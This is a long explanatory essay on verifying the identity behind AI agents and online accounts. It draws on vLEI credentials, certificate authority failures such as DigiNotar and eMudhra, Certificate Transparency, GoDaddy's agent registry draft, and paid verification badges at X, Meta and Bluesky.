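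GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes a further link, the Agent Mandate Credential, which would tie an agent to the company behind it and to the powers the company has delegated. GLEIF expects companies to run many short-lived agents and to issue and cancel their credentials frequently, perhaps "on the fly". It concedes that this may be hard for systems that need an outside issuer at every step. The obvious solution is for Booker Travel to sign its agents' credentials itself. The hotel would then have an independent check of the company but only the company's own word about the agent, which is reasonable as long as the hotel could recover its losses by suing the company.

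GLEIF describes Agent-Anchor, its own example of a vLEI for an automated agent, as a prototype. The vLEI itself is further along. Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity* reports that an international standard, ISO 17442, now covers it. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has tested it in a prototype for sharing financial data across borders.

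The parents in an LEI record are companies, not people, so the hotel may learn nothing about Anna even from an entirely correct vLEI credential. A shell company can apply for an LEI like any other company.

Cost is unlikely to stop a determined fraudster. An ordinary LEI usually costs less than about 100 dollars a year, and the vLEI issuer charges its own fee. Suppose a fraudster spends 1,000 dollars on a shell company and another 1,000 on credentials. One night in forty rooms at 300 dollars each is worth 12,000 dollars, so the fraudster comes out ahead even if the issuer revokes the credential the next morning.

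The four kinds of check compare roughly as follows.

| | Who checks | What they check | Who answers for a bad check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank KYC | The bank, or another firm it relies on | The company, its beneficial owners and its payments | The bank, to its regulator |
| A-graded phone call | The caller's phone company | The customer and the right to the number | The phone company, to the FCC |
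| Visa's approved agents | Visa | Undisclosed criteria | Depends on card rules and contracts |
| vLEI | An issuer that GLEIF has approved | The company, its representatives and their roles | Depends on the issuer's contracts and local law |

None of these arrangements automatically compensates the hotel. TD Bank's penalties went to the US government, and people who lose money to a spoofed call can't claim it from the company that graded the call. GLEIF argues that existing law can assign responsibility for what agents do, but that good evidence is missing. That seems right for a dispute between the hotel and Booker Travel, since a vLEI would show the hotel whom to sue. The argument doesn't settle whether the issuer owes the hotel anything for vouching for a shell company. If the issuer promised to cover losses up to, say, 5,000 dollars per bad credential, the hotel could recover at least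 part of its loss, and the issuer would have a strong reason to check applicants carefully.

### Stolen names, hired names and missing papers

Stricter document checks lead fraudsters to use other people's identities. A thief who has a scan of a real director's passport can pass any check that only tests whether the passport is genuine. The issuer also has to establish that the applicant is the person in the photograph, usually by comparing the photograph with a live video of the applicant. Convincing fake faces and documents are getting cheaper to make. According to Biometric Update's *AI-generated fraud accelerates push for cryptographic organizational identity*, AI-generated documents and invented organisations are increasing the pressure for credentials that software can check.

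Such credentials don't help, though, if an issuer accepts fake papers and then signs a real one.

A hired front person is harder to catch, because nothing is forged. Some company-formation firms openly provide *nominee* directors and shareholders, who lend their names to a company that someone else controls. One American firm in the 2012 experiment told the supposed terrorist financier that a working Florida company would need a local person's name on it, and that it wouldn't consider this for less than $5,000 a month. Better verification won't expose the arrangement, because the front person shows a real passport, appears on the video call and signs everything. The issuer has to ask who put up the money and who gives the instructions, or notice warning signs, such as one person being the director of sixty unrelated travel companies.

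Every document an issuer requires also shuts out some honest people. A company formation firm in St Kitts that met the proper standard asked for certified copies of a passport or driving licence and of two utility bills, plus two reference letters, one of them from a bank. A student who rents a room may have no utility bill, and a recent migrant may have no bank that will write a letter. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity.

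People can also get a low grade through no fault of their own. Convo, which provides phone calls through sign-language interpreters, told the FCC that its users' calls may receive a C because of how the service works, and that phone companies may then block them. Blocking would cut deaf callers off from the phone network.

Small operators face the same risk. The traveller who runs an agent on a laptop has no company, registration number or business address. Individuals can get an LEI only if they act in a business capacity, so this traveller can't get a vLEI. The FCC's proposal would sensibly let phone companies explain why they can't produce a document instead of failing them automatically. Issuers of agent credentials could do something similar, and also state in the credential what they did and didn't check. The hotel could then accept a prepaid booking for one room from an operator with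 a verified passport but no company, and ask for more evidence before holding forty rooms.

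## Deciding who may issue credentials, and catching false ones

Even a credential that specifies exactly what its issuer checked is worthless if the hotel was wrong to trust that issuer. The hotel already takes this risk when it fetches the key directory from booker.example. Its server accepts the file because a certificate authority has vouched that the machine sending it belongs to booker.example. An impostor who obtains a false certificate for that domain and diverts the hotel's connection can supply a false directory, then sign bookings in the operator's name. Certificate authorities have vouched for websites since the 1990s, and their failures are probably the best evidence on how to choose issuers and catch false credentials.

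### Any issuer can vouch for any site

Each browser or operating system maker decides which authorities go on its software's list, called a *root store*. An authority normally keeps its listed key, the *root* key, offline. It uses that key to sign certificates for *intermediate* keys, which it uses day to day to sign websites' certificates. A browser that visits booker.example follows the signatures from the site's certificate through an intermediate to a root in its store.

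The browser doesn't check whether booker.example chose this authority. With few exceptions, any authority in the store can sign a certificate for any domain. This design lets authorities compete for customers, and a site can move to another authority within hours if its own fails. But as Cloudflare observed in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a single authority going rogue is enough to put everyone at risk. That risk grows with the number of authorities. If each of 100 authorities has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one such failure that year is about 18%. Booker Travel can't protect itself by choosing a careful authority, because the impostor can use a different one.

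Small certificate authorities have the same power as large ones. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt accounted for almost 47% of live certificates in 2025, while one issuing key of the Croatian authority Fina had about 201 live certificates. Software that trusted both authorities would have accepted a certificate for any site from either one.

Alternatively, each issuer could be limited to its own set of names. The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, already works this way, since the registry for Ghana's .gh controls only names that end in .gh. Under a standard called DANE, sites publish their keys in the DNS, so a failure at one registry exposes only the names under it. However, the main browsers do not check DANE records.

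### Comodo's reseller

Comodo, a large certificate authority, let partner firms check applicants and order certificates on its system. On 15 March 2011 an attacker got into one partner's account, created a new user name and ordered nine certificates. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) lists the seven names they covered, including Google's mail site and the login pages of Yahoo and Skype. The attacker had prepared the list in advance. The partner's login was enough to order the certificates, so the attacker did not need Comodo's own keys.

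An internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine certificates. It knows that the attacker received at least one, for Yahoo, and that its status server already listed that certificate as revoked when somebody first tested it. The traffic came mainly from Iran. Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind the attack, since the certificates were useful only to somebody who could also redirect people's DNS lookups. That is a reasonable guess, but Comodo had an interest in blaming a government.

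Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) adds that Comodo had signed the certificates with a root key rather than an intermediate. This made a targeted response harder, because a browser maker can block one intermediate without affecting the rest of an authority's customers, but blocking a root affects everyone below it. Comodo stayed in the root stores.

### How an intruder took over DigiNotar

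A few months later, somebody broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that grew out of a collaboration of notaries. It issued website certificates, electronic signatures with legal force and certificates for the Dutch government. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what happened.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
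| 17 June | The intruder enters two public web servers through known holes in outdated software |
| 17–29 June | The intruder takes over machines in the office network |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network segment that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first forged certificate and more than 280 others |
| 18 and 20 July | The intruder issues two more batches of 124 |
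| 19 July | DigiNotar's staff discover forged certificates and start revoking them |
| 4 August | Mass interception of Google users in Iran begins |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust, and most browser makers that have not yet done so follow |
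| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

Nobody could reach the certificate servers directly from the internet, so the intruder connected through machines already under their control and disguised the remote-desktop connections as ordinary encrypted web traffic. Fox-IT did not establish exactly how the intruder crossed from the office network into the secure one. SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*, which draws on Fox-IT's interim findings, mentions weak passwords, unpatched software and missing antivirus protection on critical servers.

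DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module that signs on request without releasing them. An employee had to insert a smartcard to activate a key. But some servers signed routine lists automatically, which means their keys were already active. The intruder could sign through those servers without stealing the keys.

Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates under 53 names, including 26 for all of google.com's subdomains and 25 for the CIA's website. There may have been more. The intruder controlled all eight certificate servers and had altered some of the logs stored on them, so investigators could not rule out forgery on a server just because its logs showed none.

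DigiNotar had a daily check that compared the certificates it had issued with its customer records. The check had stopped working, and it showed a mismatch as soon as it was restored on 19 July. Staff revoked the forgeries they could find and by the end of the month believed they had contained the problem. They missed one Google certificate, whose only trace was an unexplained serial number in a deleted file.

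Somebody then used that certificate to intercept Google users in Iran. Fox-IT thinks the attack probably went like this:

1. The attacker planted false answers in the DNS servers of Iranian internet providers, so that a user who asked for Google got the address of the attacker's machine.
2. The attacker's machine presented the forged certificate.
3. The browser found a valid signature from an authority in its root store. It also asked DigiNotar's status server about the certificate, and the server answered "good", which was then the standard answer for a serial number it did not recognise.
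4. The user typed in a password, and the attacker could read it.

The status server returned that response 654,313 times, to 298,140 different IP addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of victims is uncertain, because several people can share one address and some older browsers never queried the server.

Chrome detected the forgery because Google had built a list of acceptable keys for its own sites into the browser. Users of other browsers saw nothing wrong, and a site without such a list would have had no comparable protection. Since Fox-IT could not rule out further forgeries, no one could safely rely on any certificate from the affected servers. Most victims had probably never heard of DigiNotar and had not chosen to trust it.

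### Issuers that broke the rules

Most later removals followed bad conduct, without a known break-in. In 2015 Google found that staff at Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had created test certificates for google.com without permission. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that watches public records of certificates, found about a hundred more that Symantec should not have issued. Google's Chrome team investigated and said in March that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision, which cast doubt on at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to 127. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, ending in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

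Entrust's offences look minor by comparison. In 2024 it admitted issuing more than 26,000 certificates with a formal defect and initially declined to revoke them. Nobody showed that an impostor had benefited. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, and Mozilla followed. The cutoffs took effect in November 2024, and Cloudflare reported that Entrust was using another authority, SSL.com, to keep supplying its customers.

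Chrome gave similar reasons for dropping Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) describes a pattern of failures and unmet commitments, with no measurable progress. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* presents the announcement as another example of a familiar problem, in which some certificate authorities never understand that their value must justify the risk they create.

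Outsiders can't inspect an authority's machines every day, so how it handles small, visible mistakes is some of the best evidence they have about how it would handle a serious one. This is a reason to expel a company over paperwork, even though doing so may seem harsh.

### Test certificates and guessable keys

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare DNS service that millions of devices use. Fina told Cloudflare that its staff had entered the wrong address during testing. Most of the other names on the certificates were for unregistered domains, which suggests that Fina had skipped its checks altogether. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, while those of Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare found no evidence that anybody had misused the certificates, but it could not verify Fina's claim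 to have destroyed the private keys.

The failure at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, was much more dangerous. In April 2025 it created eight intermediate keys with almost no randomness, so anybody could work out the private keys from the public certificates. The website *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains how a researcher called Wayne proved this by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys. Anyone else who had noticed the flaw could have forged a certificate for any website. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) puts the report at 18:05 UTC on Saturday 17 October 2026. Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th.

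| Issuer | Who noticed | How long the problem had lasted | How fast others acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Its staff, then a Gmail user | 9 days, then 7 weeks | Browser makers dropped it within a week of the forum post |
| Symantec | Google and Andrew Ayer | Several years | 19 months from Chrome's first proposal to full removal |
| Entrust | Browser makers and members of the public | Several years | About 5 months from notice to cutoff |
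| Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock | The Chrome team | About a year | 2 months from notice to cutoff |
| Fina | Somebody who posted on the forum Hacker News | 18 months | Microsoft blocked the certificates about 9 hours after Cloudflare told it |
| eMudhra | An outside researcher | 18 months | Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys the same day, and Chrome's final cutoff came 30 days later |

The response has become very fast when somebody demonstrates an immediate danger. Noticing the danger still takes far too long.

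### Public logs of certificates

The attack on DigiNotar led to *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Several independent organisations run the logs. The process has five steps:

1. An authority that is about to issue a certificate for booker.example sends a draft of it to at least two logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry.
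3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate.
4. Chrome and most other modern browsers reject a certificate that lacks them.
5. Booker Travel, or a monitoring service that works for it, searches the logs for its domain and raises the alarm if it finds a certificate that it never ordered.

The logs are append-only, which means that an operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. A structure called a *Merkle tree* makes this possible. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D, and C is a forged one for booker.example. The operator computes a digest of each, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until one is left:

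```
hAB  = H(hA, hB)
hCD  = H(hC, hD)
root = H(hAB, hCD)
```

The operator signs and publishes the last value, the root of the tree. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only hD and hAB. Anyone with the certificate can compute hC, combine it with hD to get hCD, combine that with hAB, and compare the result with the published root. In a log with a billion entries, a proof needs only about 30 digests.

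Suppose the log then grows by four more certificates, E to H. The new root is

new root = H(old root, hEFGH)

Anyone who saved the old root can ask for hEFGH and check whether hashing the two together produces the new root. If the operator had deleted C, the check would fail. A dishonest operator could still show one tree to Booker Travel and a different one to everyone else, so the people who watch logs have to compare the roots they receive.

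This fixes the problem Fox-IT had with DigiNotar's records, because the evidence no longer sits on machines an intruder controls. But a log doesn't prevent false certificates, and it only helps people discover them if somebody checks it. Cloudflare runs a log and sells monitoring, yet it missed Fina's certificates for 18 months. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates that named an IP address. Cloudflare also had too many certificates of its own to review by hand, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains. Its staff then misjudged two reports from outsiders before a message on a public mailing list reached the right team.

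Logs also protect only software that requires them. They contain no entries for eMudhra's eight weak intermediates from the period when the keys were exposed, so an attacker could not have fooled a browser that requires log timestamps. Much other software has no such requirement, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against it. The makers of Go, Node.js and several widely used Python packages had to publish updates. Agents and the servers that receive their requests often run on this kind of software, so a hotel that fetches key directories with an ordinary programming library may have weaker protection than a guest who visits the same address in Chrome.

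### Permitted issuers and checks from several places

Two other repairs act before an authority signs anything. A *CAA record* is an entry in the DNS in which a domain's owner names the authorities that may issue certificates for it:

```
booker.example.   CAA   0 issue "letsencrypt.org"
```

Since 2017, every authority has had to check for this record and refuse to issue a credential if it names another authority instead. The record works well against an impostor who tricks an honest authority that booker.example doesn't use. But careless staff, or an intruder who controls an authority's signing software, can ignore it.

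The other repair deals with diverted traffic. To confirm that an applicant controls booker.example, an authority typically asks the applicant to put a random value on the website or in the domain's DNS. An attacker who can reroute traffic near the authority may be able to answer in the website's place. Authorities therefore repeat the test from machines in several distant networks, most of which should still reach the real site. Since September 2025, industry rules have required authorities to refuse a certificate if the results from too many of these locations disagree, and the minimum number of remote locations rises to five on 15 December 2026.

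In 2026, attackers got around this test by hijacking domains under the country codes of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, then requesting certificates. Every test location consulted the same DNS, so they all got the same false answer. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that 32 certificates were found in the logs. *Certificati veri per domini falsi* (Fadda, 2026) reports that Let's Encrypt and ZeroSSL issued 12 of them for Google and YouTube domains. Both authorities seem to have followed the normal procedure.

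Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says that Chrome blocked the certificates and that Google used the logs to find other victims, though it could not guarantee that it had found them all. It advises domain owners to watch the logs and publish strict CAA records. Watching the logs is sound advice, but strict CAA records help less in this case, because someone who controls a domain's DNS can usually replace its CAA record too.

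Applied to the cases so far, the three repairs would do roughly the following.

| Attack or mistake | Public logs | CAA record | Several test locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen reseller login, as at Comodo | Reveal it afterwards | Stops it, if the authority itself checks the record | Stop it, if the authority itself runs the test |
| Intruder in control of the signing software, as at DigiNotar | Reveal it, or browsers reject the certificate | No help | No help |
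| Staff who skip the checks, as at Fina | Reveal it afterwards | No help | No help |
| Guessable keys, as at eMudhra | Protect browsers only | No help | No help |
| Hijacked country domain | Reveal it afterwards | Little help | No help |
| Traffic diverted near one authority | Reveal it afterwards | May help, if it names another authority | Usually stop it |

None of these measures helps against a swindler who registers booker-travel.example and gets a valid certificate for it. *Extended-validation* certificates, which also name a verified company, were supposed to help.

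### Why browser makers can expel an issuer

The logs are much more useful when someone acts on them. Browser makers have expelled several certificate authorities in the past decade, including large ones. By contrast, the body that controls who may sign American phone calls rarely expels anyone on its own initiative.

They have the means because a certificate is of little use to a website if Chrome rejects the authority that issued it. Chrome shows the site's visitors a full-page warning. Within about a week of the report on its keys, eMudhra announced that it was leaving the global market for website certificates.

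Browser makers also have the right incentives, because they do not depend on certificate fees and a forged certificate harms their own users. Chrome's policy requires an authority to offer users value that exceeds the risk of keeping it, which puts the burden of proof on the authority. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* dropped eMudhra's last remaining root for new certificates because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the known keys. The notice did not claim that this root's key was weak.

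Certificate Transparency also made removing an authority less disruptive. Chrome now usually sets a cutoff date and rejects only the authority's certificates whose earliest log timestamp is after it. Older certificates work until they expire, which gives sites time to switch to another authority. The date has to come from a log because an authority could lie about it. WoSign, a Chinese authority, had backdated certificates to get around an earlier deadline before browser makers acted against it in 2016.

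### Objections to that power

A handful of companies can close down a certificate authority's website business, and the authority can appeal only to the courts. Two of these companies, Google and Microsoft, also compete with the authorities they judge. In Unmitigated Risk's figures, Google's own authority accounted for about 9% of live certificates and Microsoft's for more than 3%. Browser makers can also set deadlines for everyone else. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Chrome will start warning visitors to sites whose certificates depend on certain authority keys.

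A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities that member states supervise. Hundreds of security researchers had objected to an earlier draft because it could have stopped browsers from removing a bad authority quickly. The final law lets browser makers take precautionary measures if they have well-founded concerns about security. Fina illustrates the researchers' concern because it was on an EU trust list while most major browsers did not accept it.

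Removing an authority also hurts sites that did nothing wrong. Mozilla's public case file, *eMudhra* (2026), links to complaints that two Indian government sites would no longer load, including the portal where small businesses register. The Dutch government had the same trouble in 2011. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, more than three weeks after the state had publicly withdrawn its trust, and the tax administration kept using some after that. Organisations often don't know which authorities they depend on. Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) quotes InfoWorld's comment that few organisations ever examine their certificate chains.

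The threat to stop trusting an authority is also less credible when the authority is very large. If Let's Encrypt failed badly, browser makers would have to choose between tolerating the failure and breaking almost half the web. Symantec got 19 months' notice, while Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock got two.

These are serious drawbacks, but the case for leaving the power with browser makers is still stronger. They usually publish their reasons, Mozilla handles complaints in public, and the date-based cutoff spares most sites. The obvious alternative is for authorities to police one another, but outsiders found most of the failures described here.

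### Four questions for an agent registry

Anyone who designs a registry of agents, or decides whether to rely on one, can take four questions from this history:

1. Can an issuer vouch only within a stated scope?
2. Does every credential it issues appear in public?
3. Can the party that an impostor imitates see the false entry?
4. Who can expel an issuer?

An issuer's scope can be limited, even on the web. After an authority under the Indian government's root issued false certificates in 2014, Google restricted that root to a short list of Indian domains. An issuer of agent credentials could similarly be limited to companies in one country's register or customers of one bank. The hotel's software has to enforce the limit, because an issuer that has lost control of its keys won't enforce it.

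GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates, runs a registry that makes it possible to answer most of these questions. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* describes the service, and Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an Internet-Draft from April, set out the design. Booker Travel would register version 1.0.0 of its agent like this:

1. It sends the registry its domain, the version number and a public key.
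2. The registry tests whether it controls booker.example, for instance by asking for a random value in the domain's DNS. If Booker Travel bought the domain from GoDaddy, its customer account is enough.
3. The agent receives an *identity certificate*, which ties its key to the name ans://v1.0.0.booker.example. A private authority signs this one. A public authority signs a second, ordinary certificate for the website.
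4. The registry records the registration and the fingerprints of both certificates in a public log built on a Merkle tree.
5. Booker Travel publishes DNS records that point to the log entry.

A new version of the agent needs a new registration.

### How GoDaddy's registry answers them

The registry certifies only that somebody controlled a domain and declared a version, not that the agent is any good, but it can do this for any domain in the world. The draft provides for many registries and doesn't limit which domains each one can certify. This would reproduce the web's original weakness, which was that any certificate authority could issue a certificate for any domain.

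GoDaddy says that the log covers every registration, version change and revocation, and that anybody can audit it. That is better than a private list, but the draft makes checking the log optional. Of its three verification levels, Bronze, Silver and Gold, only Gold includes the log. When two agents connect under the draft's sequence, the receiving side checks the caller's identity certificate against the private authority, and only the caller checks the log. A hotel that followed this sequence when receiving requests would accept a properly signed identity certificate that nobody had ever logged. The hotel should add its own log check, using the domain in the certificate to find the entry.

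One company can run both the registry and the log, as GoDaddy does. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took over such an operator could forge entries. They propose regularly publishing the root of the tree on an independent ledger and, later, having separate organisations register agents and keep the log. GoDaddy's description of its service doesn't mention either safeguard.

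An impersonated company can find a false entry by checking the registry, but a company that has never used the registry has no reason to check, and Cloudflare's experience suggests that even specialists forget. The registry could help by writing to the contact address of every domain it registers. Publicity also disadvantages honest operators, because their competitors can see every new version of an agent that they release.

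If a new operator passes the domain test for a name that already has an active registration, the draft requires the registry to revoke the old one. This makes sense when a domain changes hands, but it also means that an attacker who hijacked booker.example through its country registry would get a valid registration and the real agent would lose its own. A waiting period with a warning to the previous holder would reduce that risk.

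The draft opens with the story of a payment agent that can't tell its supplier's domain from a look-alike. The compulsory parts of the scheme don't solve this, because the look-alike's owner would pass the domain test. Applicants can optionally add a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) or other evidence about the company.

Nobody can yet expel a registry on behalf of everyone else. Courtney and colleagues leave governance to future work and suggest a standards body like the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules. Such a body would supply only half of the web's arrangement, because the Forum writes the rules but browser makers expel the certificate authorities. Under the vLEI, it is clearer who can remove an issuer, because GLEIF signs each issuer's credential and can withdraw it.

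In GoDaddy's scheme, whoever maintains the list of registries that the hotel's software accepts has the role closest to a browser maker's. Under the draft, a software kit supplies that list. It at first installs the root certificate of a single registry and would later download a list from a "Federation Registry". Whoever runs that later list will decide which registries are accepted, so it should be somebody who doesn't sell registrations. Until then, a hotel, or the company that filters its traffic, can delete a bad registry's root certificate from its own servers.

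## When the party being checked pays the checker

An issuer that sells credentials earns a fee when it approves an applicant and often earns nothing when it refuses one. Suppose an issuer charges operators 1,000 dollars per approval, a careful check costs it 300 dollars, and a glance at the application costs 20. If it checks carefully and rejects a swindler, it loses 300 dollars. If it glances at the application and approves the swindler, it makes 980. When the swindler then books forty rooms with stolen cards, a hotel loses 12,000 dollars, but the hotel isn't the issuer's customer and probably can't make the issuer pay.

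In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman describes the same pressure on companies that sell seals to websites, and thinks it makes tough rules particularly unlikely. An issuer has a reason to resist, because applicants will stop buying a credential that nobody believes. But relying parties can take years to notice that the checks have got worse, and until they do, the issuer can sell credentials on the reputation its earlier checks earned. Twitter weakened the checks behind its blue badge almost overnight.

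### Twitter's free check and its faults

Twitter introduced its verification badge in 2009 because impostors were opening accounts in celebrities' names. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), Twitter confirmed who was behind an account before granting the badge, and could contact that person or company. Twitter charged no fee for it. By 2022, an account had to be "active, notable, and authentic".

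The notability rule shut out most people, however easily they could prove who they were. It also led users to read the badge as a mark of importance. In November 2017 Twitter paused the programme after giving a badge to an organiser of the white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, which many people took as an endorsement. In May 2021 it opened applications to ordinary users, then stopped because demand was too high and it had verified some fake accounts. Elon Musk, who bought the company in October 2022, called this a "lords & peasants system". His criticism of the limited access was fair, but the badge did usually mean that somebody had checked the account.

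### The paid badge

Twitter's staff wrote a long document warning that a paid badge would confuse users and help impostors. The company went ahead on 9 November 2022, selling the badge as part of a subscription for 7.99 dollars a month. Accounts with new badges soon posed as Donald Trump, Rudy Giuliani, LeBron James, the games company Valve and the drug maker Eli Lilly. The company paused sales two days after the launch.

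The false Lilly account announced on 10 November that insulin was now free, and the real company had to deny it. Lilly's shares fell by a little over 4% the next day. The evidence that the post caused the fall is weak, though many people blamed it for wiping billions of dollars off the company's value. The shares fell a day after the post, and health-care shares in general also fell that day while the wider market rose. The post may have contributed, but nobody has shown how much.

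When sales resumed on 12 December, buyers now needed an account at least 90 days old, a confirmed phone number and no recent profile changes. Companies could get a gold check and governments a grey one. Subscribers' posts also got priority in search results and replies. From April 2023 the company began removing the old badges from accounts that didn't subscribe, so some genuine accounts lost the mark while strangers could buy it.

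Twitter became X in July 2023 and later that year began to offer a voluntary identity check based on government documents. A subscriber who passed it got the same blue badge as one who hadn't, but a line on the account page included the words "ID verified" instead of just "verified".

### The Commission's decision

The European Union's Digital Services Act bars large platforms from designing their pages in ways that deceive users or distort their choices. The rule has applied to X only since 28 August 2023, so the decision of 5 December 2025 covers the later version of the paid badge, not the impersonations of November 2022.

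The European Commission found that X had kept the old symbol and the word "verified" while replacing the check behind them. Users had relied on that symbol for 13 years, and other platforms used similar marks for accounts they had vetted more strictly. X replied that humans reviewed every application to some degree. The Commission calculated that the average review took 53 to 79 seconds, based on the numbers of applications and reviewers and the assumption that reviewers worked 40 to 60 hours a week.

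Several other findings supported the case:

- The explanation of what the badge meant was three clicks away from a user's timeline.
- X had admitted in its own risk assessment that some users might wrongly think it had verified subscribers' identities.
- X had done no research on how users understood the badge.
- X gave subscribers' replies more visibility, without telling readers that this was paid for.
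- X profited, because the badge's old reputation helped to sell subscriptions.

The decision also cites evidence that the wrong people were buying the badge. In a study of 2.85 million accounts, those that promoted cryptocurrencies were more likely to gain the badge after the change. In another case, a customer of a travel booking service was missing a refund and complained to what looked like the company's official account, but it was a fake account with a badge that tried to defraud people.

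X argued that press coverage and its help pages had explained the badge's new meaning, that every verification system makes mistakes, and that it aimed to reduce fake accounts. Germany's regulator had also found the explanation transparent in an early, cursory assessment. The European Commission answered that the law doesn't oblige X to verify anyone or to use a particular method. It said that reducing the share of fake accounts might be desirable but would not make the word "verified" true. That seems right, and it means the decision rules against a misleading label but leaves platforms free to sell badges. X's claim that users understood the new meaning is harder to accept, since more than half of respondents in a survey cited in the decision still thought the badge required proof of identity.

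Of the 120 million euro fine, 45 million was for the badge and the rest was for X's advertising archive and for obstructing researchers who wanted data. On the badge, the Commission told X to stop calling users verified without a reliable check, explain the mark clearly, stop boosting these accounts misleadingly and publicise the changes. The Commission did not publish the decision itself. A committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

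### The appeal and the new label

X and Musk appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*. The appeal did not suspend the payment, but X could either pay or provide a financial guarantee. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reports that it paid. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court, and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

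Meanwhile, X now tells users in the European Economic Area on its help page that it calls subscribers "Premium" instead of "verified", and that the blue check does not mean it has verified anyone's ID. X adds, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the violations, most of which concerned researchers' access to data, and its spokesman called the measures "an important step in the right direction" (The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026)).

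The new word is accurate, but X kept the old symbol. Later that month, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) still argued in *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that scammers could exploit the confusion. They think the greatest danger is how X's algorithm treats accounts with the badge. If they are right, changing the label deals with only part of the problem, because scammers may still reach more people by subscribing.

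### Badges at Meta and Bluesky

Meta began selling badges for Facebook and Instagram in 2023 but kept an identity check. As of June 2024, individual subscribers to Meta Verified had to supply a government photo ID. Meta loses a subscription whenever it turns someone away, so it faces the same pressure as X, but a stranger can't get a badge in Eli Lilly's name simply by paying. A swindler who uses their own name and passport can still qualify, because Meta checks their identity, not their honesty. Meta also let notable accounts keep the badges they had received free, so the same symbol covers two kinds of check.

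Bluesky, a smaller network, started giving out free blue checks in April 2025. It checks some accounts itself and lets selected organisations, called trusted verifiers, check others. *The New York Times*, for example, can vouch for its own reporters. Users can tap the check to see who vouched for the account, and a verifier's own badge has a different shape. The check stops being valid if the account changes its name. Anyone with a website can also use its domain name as an account name, which proves control of the domain in much the same way as an agent's key directory does.

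| | What the applicant needed | Who decided | Price of the badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter until November 2022 | Notability and a confirmed identity | Twitter | Free |
| X since December 2022 | A subscription, a phone number and no obvious sign of deception | X | About 8 dollars a month at launch |
| Meta Verified, for individuals | A subscription and a photo ID | Meta | About 12 dollars a month at launch, on the web |
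| Bluesky since April 2025 | Confirmation by Bluesky or a trusted verifier | Bluesky or the verifier | Free |

Bluesky's delegation works well where the verifier already knows who it is verifying. A newspaper knows who its reporters are, earns no fee for verifying them and would be embarrassed by a mistake. Delegation helps much less for a freelancer or a one-person travel firm that no verifier employs.

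### How much a badge tells the reader

The value of a badge as evidence depends on how much more often genuine accounts have it than impostors do:

ratio = P(badge | genuine) ÷ P(badge | impostor)

To get the odds that an account with the badge is genuine, multiply the odds before seeing the badge by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × ratio

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Twitter. They describe accounts that use the name of a well-known company.

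| | Before open sale | After open sale | After, if impostors are keener buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts with the badge | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Impostors with the badge | 1% | 20% | 40% |
| Ratio | 60 | 2 | 0.5 |
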